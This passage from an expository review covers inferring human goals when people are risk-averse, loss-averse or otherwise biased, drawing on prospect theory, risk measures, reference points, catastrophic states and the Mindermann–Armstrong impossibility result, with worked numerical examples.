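Lazzati and Metelli's model allows a person's choices to depend on what they have already earned. In their example, someone with nothing may prefer a sure €50 to a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing, but may take the gamble if they already have €1,000. The usual IRL models can't represent this unless the state includes past earnings, because they assume that people in the same state always have the same choice probabilities. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small decision problem with monetary rewards, ten gave answers that depended on the money collected so far. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the result suggests that the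 usual assumption often fails.

Even when the rewards are known, a few choices reveal little about the utility curve. If the driver from the first example maximises expected utility, hanging back shows only that losing 2 feels less than a tenth as bad as losing 10. Both of these curves fit:

| Loss | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

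Suppose a person must choose between a sure loss of 8 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10. Someone with the first curve accepts the sure loss, because 0.20 is less than 0.30, while someone with the second takes the risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise whenever the rewards or the dynamics change. They also show that if nothing in the environment is random, every utility curve leads to the same choices, so the learner can't infer anything about attitudes to risk.

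Cheng and colleagues design the options so that each choice reveals more. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a driver judges an option by the average of its worst 20 per cent of outcomes or its worst 50 per cent. The first kind of driver would treat a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 as a certain loss of 5, and the second as a certain loss of 2. Both would accept a certain loss of 1 to avoid the gamble, and both would reject a certain loss of 6, so neither offer would distinguish them. A certain loss of 3.5 distinguishes them best, because either driver would be worse off by 1.5, by their own measure, if they chose as the other does.

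The learner then gives each candidate a weight of

exp(−k × total regret)

where regret is how much worse the person's choices were than the best ones for that candidate, and k sets how fast the learner draws conclusions. Cheng and colleagues scale costs so that the largest is 1, which makes the regret in this example 0.15. With k = 4, as in their main experiments, one answer multiplies the wrong candidate's weight by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. Ten such answers would leave odds of about 400 to one in favour of the right candidate.

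The possible outcomes need at least three levels of severity. If the only outcomes were a collision and no collision, everyone would choose the option with the lower chance of a collision, whatever their attitude to risk. With 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, while designed questions identified it much faster. The simulated people always answered perfectly. When Cheng and colleagues left the right candidate off the list, the learner assigned high confidence to the closest one available.

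### An error to remove or a preference to respect

None of these methods determines whether an assistant should share a person's caution. Cheng and colleagues argue that a full model of human values should probably include that caution. One of their intended uses is automated financial advice, and financial advisers routinely ask clients how much risk they want to take. Lazzati and Metelli likewise want a system that imitates a person to copy that person's attitude to risk as well as their goals. The axioms of coherent risk measures also began as conditions for assessing risk rationally, so a person who follows them isn't obviously making a mistake.

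But the same caution can look like a mistake when choices repeat. Suppose the driver faces the original choice on 100 separate trips, and a collision only dents the bumper. Hanging back every time costs 200. Following closely every time costs 100 on average, and the worst 20 per cent of totals average about 144. The driver's own rule therefore favours following closely if applied to the total, but hanging back if applied to each trip. The caution is much harder to call an error if a collision could kill the driver, because good luck on later trips can't make up for a death.

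Singh and colleagues apply the risk measure again at each stage, arguing that this keeps a person's assessments rational over time. Calculated this way, following closely counts as 5 on each of the 100 trips, or 500 in total, so the driver should hang back. The choice of method therefore partly determines whether the learner treats the driver as consistent. Showing the driver both calculations and asking which one they accept would give the learner some evidence that their driving can't provide.

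Caution that comes from not knowing the odds is easier to deal with, because an assistant may be able to supply them. Researchers could tell the cautious driver in the simulator that the other car brakes 30 per cent of the time. If the driver then moved closer, at least some of the original gap would have come from a false belief or uncertainty about the odds, and an assistant that knew the odds wouldn't need to reproduce that part of the gap. If the driver stayed six car lengths back, a dislike of risk would be a more likely explanation.

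An assistant can use these distinctions only if the learner has kept costs, beliefs and attitudes to risk separate. With a collision cost of 10 and a separate record of the driver's caution, it can keep its distance for a driver who endorses that caution and follow closely for one who regrets it. An assistant that has only the inflated collision cost of 20 can't treat the two drivers differently, and it will still take the 30 per cent risk that the first driver would accept a cost of 8 to avoid.

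## Correcting for loss aversion and reference points

Someone who has 100 turns down a coin flip that would either add 15 or take away 10, although it would gain them 2.5 on average. They compare each outcome with the 100 they have now, and give a loss 2.25 times the weight of a gain of the same size. To them, the flip is worth

0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −3.75

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 arrived as a gift a minute ago, and the person still thinks of themselves as having 90. Keeping the 100 counts as a gain of 10. The flip leads either to 115, a gain of 25, or to 90, no change. The flip is worth 12.5, which is more than 10, so the person accepts it.

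The final amounts are the same in both cases: 115 or 90 with the flip, and 100 without it. If r(x) is the reward for ending up with x, turning down the flip requires

0.5 × r(115) + 0.5 × r(90) < r(100)

and accepting it requires the opposite. No reward function defined on final amounts can fit both choices. A coherent risk measure can't fit them either, because adding 10 to every outcome changes the value of both options by the same amount. To explain the choices, a learner needs to know the person's reference point, the level from which they count gains and losses. It was 100 without the gift and 90 with it.

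### How prospect theory values a choice

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into a form called cumulative prospect theory. In both versions, a person first frames the choice, which includes settling on a reference point, and then values the options. If x is the distance from the reference point, the value function is

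v(x) = xᵃ for gains

v(x) = −λ · (−x)ᵃ for losses

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the extra weight on losses. An exponent a below 1 means each further unit matters less, so going from 10 to 20 feels like a bigger change than going from 110 to 120. Tversky and Kahneman allowed different exponents for gains and losses but estimated the same value for both.

People also distort probabilities. The weighting function is

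w(p) = pᶜ / [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c)

With c = 0.61, a 5 per cent chance counts as 13 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as 79 per cent.

The 1979 version applied such a curve to each outcome separately, which can make a gamble seem better than a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. Suppose ten different prizes between 9.0 and 9.9 each have a 10 per cent chance. The curve turns each 10 per cent into about 19 per cent, so the gamble seems worth 17.6, more than a sure 10. To avoid this, Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people first discard obviously inferior options. The cumulative version instead applies the curve to the chance of winning a given prize or a better one. The weight on the best prize is w(0.1), the weight on the next is w(0.2) − w(0.1), and so on, so the ten weights add up to 1.

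Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from just 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The table shows the median sure amount that the students considered equal in value to each gamble.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
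| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students sought risk when they had a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoided it when they had a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. Twenty-two of the 25 showed this full pattern. A learner that gave each person a single level of caution would therefore get about half of these choices wrong. The median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent, 2.25 for λ, and, for c, 0.61 with gains and 0.69 with losses.

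The students' answers also show the effect of crossing the reference point. One question started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss grew by $30, the median student needed the possible win to grow by $62 to compensate. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, which turned every loss into a gain. The median student then needed only $29 more in the larger prize to make up for a $30 cut in the smaller one. A utility curve for total wealth would need an implausibly sharp bend within $70 to produce both answers.

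The opening example leaves out the theory's exponent and weighting function. With all the 1992 estimates, the person would narrowly refuse the flip even after the gift, because the flip would be worth 7.1 and the sure gain 7.6. If the flip could win 20 instead of 15, the person would again refuse it without the gift, when it is worth −1.9, and accept it with the gift, when it is worth 8.4 against 7.6 for the sure gain.

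### One person, two inferred rewards

A learner that ignores the reference point can treat the conflicting choices as noise. In the simplified example with β = 0.5, the person accepts the flip 13 per cent of the time without the gift and 78 per cent of the time with it. If both situations are equally common, the overall rate is 46 per cent. The learner then infers that the person is almost indifferent to the flip, although they have a clear preference in each situation.

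The alternative is to infer a separate reward for each situation. Suppose the reward for going from 100 to 115 is fixed at 15. The choices without the gift then imply a reward of −22.5 for going from 100 to 90, while the choices with the gift imply −10. Each reward function predicts the choices in its own situation perfectly, so checking the fit would not expose the problem. But an assistant trained only on choices without gifts would turn down flips that the person would accept after receiving a gift.

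A learner that knows both reference points and λ would infer a cost of 10 each time. Knowing the bias corrects the error here but, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations, may not make the person more informative than an unbiased one.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) puts cumulative prospect theory inside the softmax rule, modeling people as choosing noisily according to distorted values and probabilities. The algorithm takes the true rewards and odds as given and estimates only the distortions. The results therefore show whether prospect theory can describe people's choices, but not whether it helps a learner infer what people want.

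In their driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a different fine. The light turned red either 5 or 95 per cent of the time. Some questions stated the odds, others described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and others gave no figure. Participants had eight seconds for some answers and unlimited time for others.

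Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent and accelerating was better on average. They did not seem careless, since they picked the better option 93 per cent of the time when one option was much better. The noisy-rational model can't predict that most people will choose the worse option. The prospect-theory model matched their answers much better than the noisy-rational model when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent, and about as well when it was 95 per cent.

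The 1992 estimates show how this choice could mislead a learner. They imply that a driver would treat a 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket, which costs $25 on average, like a sure fine of $41. If the fine for lateness were $40, the driver would stop rather than risk the ticket. A risk-neutral learner would then have to conclude that the driver dislikes a $500 ticket at least as much as losing $800.

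Loss aversion does not affect this calculation. The choice is between two kinds of fine, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that λ can be estimated only from gambles that mix gains and losses.

The prospect-theory model's better fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same answers they had used to fit it, and the prospect-theory model has six adjustable numbers while the noisy-rational model has one. In a follow-up with simulated drivers, the prospect-theory model could also match drivers who usually ran a light that turned red 95 per cent of the time. Since the model can fit both excessive caution and recklessness, its fit doesn't show why people stopped.

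In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable design in 75 per cent of the trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the robot reached for a different cup, and the pairs finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). Participants also rated the robot as more efficient with this model, though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

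The experiment shows that a robot works better with people when it predicts their choices correctly, but it is weak evidence for prospect theory. The two towers differed by only one point on average, so someone who put the chance of success at 19 per cent instead of 20 would have been right to build the stable one. The 1992 estimates predict that people would choose the unstable tower, because they inflate a 20 per cent chance to 26 per cent. The model matched people's choices only because Kwon and colleagues fitted new parameter values to those choices.

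A smaller study gives a fairer test. Seventeen people crossed two mazes, each with two versions that had different rewards, one occurring with 95 per cent probability and the other with 5 per cent. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict the route through the other. The prospect-theory model predicted the new routes better (p < 0.05). In the test maze, 12 people gave up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, while 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern for small probabilities.

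### Choosing the reference point

Prospect theory predicts choices only once the analyst has supplied a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice. A driver might compare a journey with the usual time, the satnav's estimate or last week's traffic jam. Suppose the motorway takes 40 minutes, while a shortcut takes either 30 or 48 with equal probability. With λ = 2.25 and no other distortions, the driver's choice depends on the comparison:

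| Reference point | Motorway | Shortcut | Value of each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Loses 10 | Loses 0 or 18 | −22.5 and −20.25 | Shortcut |
| 40 minutes | No gain or loss | Gains 10 or loses 8 | 0 and −4 | Motorway |
| 50 minutes | Gains 10 | Gains 20 or 2 | 10 and 11 | Shortcut |

This driver takes the motorway only if the reference point is between about 34 and 46 minutes. An observer who knows the value of time and λ can therefore infer a range of reference points from the choice, and narrow it by varying the journey times.

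If λ is unknown, one kind of choice isn't enough to separate it from the reference point. In the opening example, the flip was worse than keeping 100 by 3.75, with λ = 2.25 and a reference point of 100. The difference would be the same for a person with λ = 3 and a reference point of 96.25. If the stakes doubled to +30 and −20, the difference would be 7.5 for the person with λ = 2.25 and 11.25 for the person with λ = 3, so a learner that knew β could tell them apart.

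Many models use the person's own expectations as the reference point. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, a gain is an outcome better than the person has learned to expect. One of their examples models a ride-sharing passenger's response to price changes, using rewards and probabilities taken from a company's data on prices and travel times.

This kind of reference point moves with the options. With losses weighted by 2.25, the estimated value of the coin flip settles at −2.3 without the gift, compared with 0 for refusing. With the gift, it settles at 7.7, compared with 10, so the person refuses by the same margin both times. A learner using this model can represent loss aversion, but not someone who refuses the flip without the gift and accepts it with the gift. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome and checking whether the choice reverses would therefore help tell the two kinds of reference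 point apart.

Expectations can also hide loss aversion completely. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates people with prospect-theory preferences playing games against AI systems that maximise average reward. It cites a proof that if people's reference point is the outcome they expect and the players never randomise, the game's stable outcomes are the same as for people without loss aversion, because nobody experiences a gain or a loss when everything happens as expected. A learner that watched only predictable situations would get no information about λ, and could make large errors once chance played a part.

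### When the reference point moves

A reference point can also move during a task. Suppose the person with 100 loses 10, and someone offers them the original flip again. If they still compare everything with 100, refusing leaves them with a loss of 10, which feels like −22.5. The flip leads to a gain of 5 or a loss of 20, which feels like −20 on average, so they take it. If they have got used to having 90, their reference point has moved and they refuse the flip, as they did at the start.

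Suppose that after each round, the reference point moves halfway towards what the person actually has:

| Rounds since the loss | Reference point | Value of the flip compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 95 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 92.5 | −2.2 |
| Many | 90 | −3.75 |

The money and the offer stay the same, but the person first prefers to gamble and then prefers not to. Most IRL methods would average over the change. An analyst who checked whether the behaviour faded with practice might mistake the change for learning. A learner that assumed a fixed reference point of 100 would also wrongly attribute the later refusals to a change in the person's goals or a run of errors.

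A learner can handle a shifting reference point by treating it as a hidden part of the state and estimating how fast it moves. This adds at least one unknown to a problem that already has too many. That speed is easier to estimate after a clear event, such as an unexpected bonus, when the analyst knows roughly where the reference point started.

Waldner and colleagues mention the disposition effect, in which investors hold losing investments too long and sell winning ones too early. If investors use the purchase price as their reference point, a learner needs that price as an input. Without it, two people who hold the same shares and want the same thing may seem to have opposite attitudes to risk.

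### How large loss aversion is

Many researchers have applied λ = 2.25, estimated from Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, to other people. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10. That interval describes the average across studies, not how much λ varies from person to person. In Brown and colleagues' 2021 working paper, the median estimate was 1.69, and about 6 per cent of estimates were below 1, which would mean that gains count for more than losses.

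Other reviews reached lower figures. Brown and colleagues describe one by Walasek and colleagues, who fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and found an average of 1.31. Another, covering studies of consumers' brand choices, found 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. The review of raw data avoids mixing different definitions of λ, but it covers far fewer experiments.

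The choice of figure makes a large difference to the correction. Suppose that a person acts as if losing 10 costs them 22.5, and the learner divides by an assumed λ to remove the bias:

| Assumed λ | Source | Value of the coin flip | Corrected cost of losing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | 0.95 | 17.2 |
| 1.69 | Median in Brown and colleagues | −0.95 | 13.3 |
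| 1.955 | Mean in Brown and colleagues | −2.3 | 11.5 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | −3.75 | 10 |

At 1.31, the person would accept the original flip, so even the direction of the predicted choice is uncertain.

An estimate of λ also depends on the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses differ. For someone with exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, although their behaviour is identical. An analyst who borrows λ from another study needs to borrow its exponents and units as well, or use a study with equal exponents.

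Critics of loss aversion argue that the average hides a more basic problem, that whether the effect appears depends on the design of the experiment. In experiments by Walasek and Stewart, people seemed loss-averse when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses up to $20, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. People may judge an amount partly by how it ranks among the others they have seen. If so, a $20 loss in the first design would seem large because it was the worst on offer, while a $20 gain would seem middling.

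People may show no loss aversion at all when the stakes are small. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a record in FORRT's replication database, describes a dispute over a 2020 paper that defended the effect. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the paper's result with its original method. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people in which gains and losses were symmetrical and appeared in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

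Inertia can look like loss aversion too. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, notes that people may keep what they have because they don't bother to change, rather than because giving it up feels like a loss. He thinks risky bets may provide better evidence, but mainly when the stakes are material. In IRL, someone who stays on a familiar route could be avoiding a loss or just following a habit. Requiring an active choice between the old and new routes would remove the advantage that inertia gives the old one.

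Brown and colleagues found that few features of the experiments had much effect on the average estimate of λ, which counts against the idea that loss aversion is entirely a product of poor design. But a learner has to correct for one person's loss aversion in one setting, and the average is a poor guide to it. It is safer to estimate λ from the person's own choices between mixed gambles with known rewards, using stakes and ranges similar to those in the task. If that isn't possible, the learner can give λ a prior that runs from about 1 to above 2, and check whether its conclusions about the reward hold across that range.

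### When a loss leads to catastrophe

Some people who seem loss-averse may be right to fear losses. A courier has 10 in the bank and will lose their van if the balance reaches zero. Without the van, they would miss out on future earnings worth 12.5. Losing the original coin flip would therefore cost them 22.5 in total, and the flip is worth

0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × (10 + 12.5) = −3.75

The courier has no bias but behaves exactly like the loss-averse person. If a learner had no information about the van and divided the apparent cost by 2.25, it would estimate the cost of losing at 10. An assistant using that estimate would recommend the flip, leaving the courier worse off by 3.75 on average.

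*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that this can happen throughout a long series of decisions. Chen's agent has resources and permanently stops if they fall to zero. At each step, it chooses between a safe change and a risky one. It plans perfectly, values every unit equally and knows the true odds, so it has none of the distortions in prospect theory.

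In one example, the safe option adds 1 to the agent's total, while the risky option adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky option is better by 4.1 per step on average. But when the total is below 30, a single loss would end the run, so the agent chooses the safe option until it can survive one.

When resources are shrinking, the agent does the opposite. Suppose the safe option always loses 16 units, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50. The risky option is worse by 2 on average, but within 16 units of zero the safe option guarantees ruin. The agent gambles there because only a win can delay ruin. To an observer, it seems to avoid risk when things are going well and seek it when they are going badly, as people do in many of Tversky and Kahneman's problems.

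Chen also calculates how much more value the agent loses from a bad result than it gains from a good one. Far from zero, the danger of ruin lowers the value of the agent's position by an amount that shrinks by a constant factor, z, with every win. If wins and losses are the same size and p is the chance of winning, z is the solution between 0 and 1 of

γ · [p · z + (1 − p)/z] = 1

With p = 0.65 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, z is 0.47. A win removes 53 per cent of the remaining effect of the danger, while a loss increases it by 114 per cent. The increase is 2.14 times the reduction, and this ratio always equals 1/z.

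This figure is close to the 2.25 from 1992, but only because of the chosen odds: the ratio is 1.55 when p is 0.55 and 4.34 when p is 0.8. The ratio also measures something different from λ. Chen's agent always takes the risky option when it is far from zero, whereas someone with a λ of 2.14 would refuse many gambles that are good on average. Chen warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of psychological loss aversion and doesn't claim that the model explains human behaviour.

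In such cases, the learner should correct its model of the dynamics and leave the reward unchanged. Chen's agent is an ordinary optimal planner, so standard IRL can interpret its choices as long as the learner's model includes the catastrophic state and its consequences. The learner makes a mistake when it analyses each choice as a separate gamble. The risk of this mistake may be greatest when the stakes are large. Critics accept loss aversion most readily there, but a large loss is also more likely to have real consequences that the data leave out.

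Catastrophe can't explain why the person changed their mind after the gift, because the flip would have left them with the same final amounts either way. Chen's model has no reference points, so it predicts the same choice both times. This suggests two separate tests. An analyst can describe the same final amounts as gains or as losses and see whether the choice changes. The analyst can also move the person further from ruin and see whether they become more willing to take the flip. With another 1,000 in the bank, the courier would accept it, since losing 10 would no longer mean losing the van. The loss-averse person would go back to refusing once they were used to having 1,100.

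## Inferring goals when the bias itself is unknown

Each correction so far assumes a particular bias, and assuming the wrong one can make the inference worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that relied on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

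The alternative is to infer the bias and the goal together from the person's behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

### Why behaviour fits every goal

Mindermann and Armstrong use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's skills and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

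p(R) = π

The learner observes only the human's policy, π. Even with complete information about π and the environment, it can pair any reward function with some planner that produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Suppose the walker from the first section now takes the main road every morning. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would recommend |
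|---|---|---|
| Plans well but overestimates how often the park gate is locked | Short journeys | The park |
| Perfectly rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the road, 0 for the park | The road |
| Perfectly anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the road, 0 for the park | The park |
| Indifferent: takes the road out of habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
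| The first planner in reverse: takes the route that seems worst | Long journeys | The road, or something slower |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs "degenerate". The anti-rational pair leads to the correct route here only because there are two routes and the walker always takes the wrong one.

An assistant can't fully protect itself by acting cautiously. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the assistant has to choose between two actions, the one it rejects might be better by 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it could still lose 1 on average, which is half the maximum. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that extends this to larger problems, showing that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

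Watching the walker in more places doesn't rule out the last pair in the table, because in every environment someone who picks the worst option for a reversed goal behaves exactly like someone who picks the best option for the original goal.

The problem remains even if the learner knows that the person chooses noisily but sensibly. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the learner must infer the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the dynamics from behaviour. By their formula, a problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 211 unknowns, while the policy provides only 10 numbers from which to infer them.

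### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. Their proof that degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. A brief extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy.
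2. Another brief instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, it is "ignore the reward and follow this policy". For the rational pair, it is "give a reward of 1 to whatever this policy does".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of all.

For example, if the shortest program has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, the indifferent pair needs at most 10,100 bits. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two sign changes, so a reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

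The proof depends on a programming language in which these instructions are short. It also doesn't show that the correct pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture this, arguing that a correct pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method.

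The conjecture matters because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a 100-bit advantage gives odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If the correct pair were the shortest, this prior could still favour it overwhelmingly over the indifferent pair. The prior helps much less to distinguish the correct pair from the reversed one. If the changes of sign took 10 bits, the odds between the two would be at most about 1,000 to one, and they could favour either.

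The argument may also prove too much. A similar proof would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of a physical theory from its starting conditions, since a "law" that just lists everything that happens is not much longer than the shortest theory. Physicists separate them anyway, partly because they can set up new starting conditions and watch the same laws operate. Someone observing a person can rarely do the equivalent, which would be to change the person's goal while keeping the planner the same, although tasks with known rewards come close.

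### What assumptions about people can add

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of inferring goals, but they say a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The proof also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

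Turning these shared judgements into rules is hard. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their values.

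If biases are efficient shortcuts that suited our ancestors' surroundings, a learner could try to work out which planner evolution would have produced. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject the approach's assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Weaker assumptions are enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the learner can discard the anti-rational and reversed pairs. It can discard the indifferent pair if people would behave differently with different goals. The perfectly rational pair needs a separate reward for whatever the person does in each state, so the learner can mostly exclude it by attaching rewards only to places and outcomes.

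Few people would dispute these assumptions, but the assumptions are not enough to resolve harder cases, such as whether the walker is wrong about the gate or dislikes the park. Either could be true of a competent person with an ordinary goal.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover an unfamiliar bias from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because a reversed planner could also stay the same across tasks. They therefore added a second assumption, in two versions.

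The first version gives the learner the person's reward in some of the tasks. The learner learns the planner from those tasks and then uses that planner to infer the rewards in the others. The second version gives the learner none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

Both versions use a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated rounds of the Bellman update. It takes a map and a reward function as inputs and outputs the probability of each action in each state. The network is differentiable, which means that the learner can calculate how a small change in any number inside it, or in the reward, would affect the output. The learner can therefore improve either the planner or the reward by reducing the same cost:

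cost = −Σᵢ Σₛ,ₐ πᵢ(a | s) · ln f(a | s; wᵢ, rᵢ, θ)

Here πᵢ is the person's policy on map wᵢ, rᵢ is the reward there, and f is the network's prediction. The network's parameters θ represent the planner. The learner adjusts θ with the rewards held fixed to learn the planner, and adjusts r with θ held fixed to infer a reward.

Shah and colleagues used random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward and moves sometimes slipped sideways. When some rewards were known, the learner trained a planning network on 7,000 grids and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When none were known, it first trained the planning network to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 extra simulated grids. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 grids.

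The simulated people were either unbiased or had one of five biases: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence (overestimating the chance of the most likely outcome) or underconfidence. Each type had a consistent and a noisy version, making 12 in all. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner collected by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the results when using an exact planner that assumes the person is close to optimal, instead of the network.

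| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy-rational | Network, learns planner, some rewards known | Network, learns planner, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
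| Unbiased, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either of the two standard planners. For consistent people, however, planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. When some rewards were known, learning the bias scored at most 5 points higher than assuming optimality for these people, and sometimes a few points lower. The exact planner scored 5 to 15 points higher than the learned one for the same people, even though its model of most of them was wrong.

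The network's own limited planning horizon probably caused part of the loss. It ran only ten rounds of updates, and each round carries information about a reward roughly one square further, so distant rewards may have had little effect on its predictions.

This pattern doesn't hold for noisy people. The exact planner collected less than a tenth of the available reward for two of them, probably because its noise level was set for much more consistent choices. Its average over all 12 types was well below that of the learned planners. An exact planner with the right noise level might have done better than both, but Shah and colleagues don't report that test.

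When the learner knew no rewards, it had to start from a perfect planner. The version without that start collected only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72 per cent of an unbiased person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour but were each wrong, as Mindermann and Armstrong's proof would suggest.

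Schwarzer and colleagues' later robot-arm system infers rewards directly from movements, so it doesn't plan through a network. But like the first version of Shah and colleagues' method, it needs many examples with known rewards. Real people are unlikely to provide thousands of complete policies, and their biases may differ between tasks.

### Tasks where the goal is known

Rawat and Rust point to tennis as a setting where an analyst can reasonably treat the reward as known. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) gives a server a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it, then uses the direction of each serve (left, right or at the receiver's body) to estimate what the server believes about the chances of success.

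Three models were fitted to ten pairings of elite tennis players. In the first, the server thinks only about the current serve and ignores the second chance that follows a fault. In the second, the server thinks about the current point, and in the third, the whole game. Each model had its own estimate of the server's beliefs.

On a standard criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, the single-serve model scored best for three pairings, the single-point model for four and the whole-game model for one. A descriptive model with no planner scored best for the other two.

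The single-serve model did surprisingly well because its fitted beliefs could imitate foresight. For example, under those beliefs, second serves were less likely to be faults but also less likely to lead to winning the rally. Even when knowing the reward lets us distinguish a goal from a bias, we may therefore be unable to tell which bias it is.

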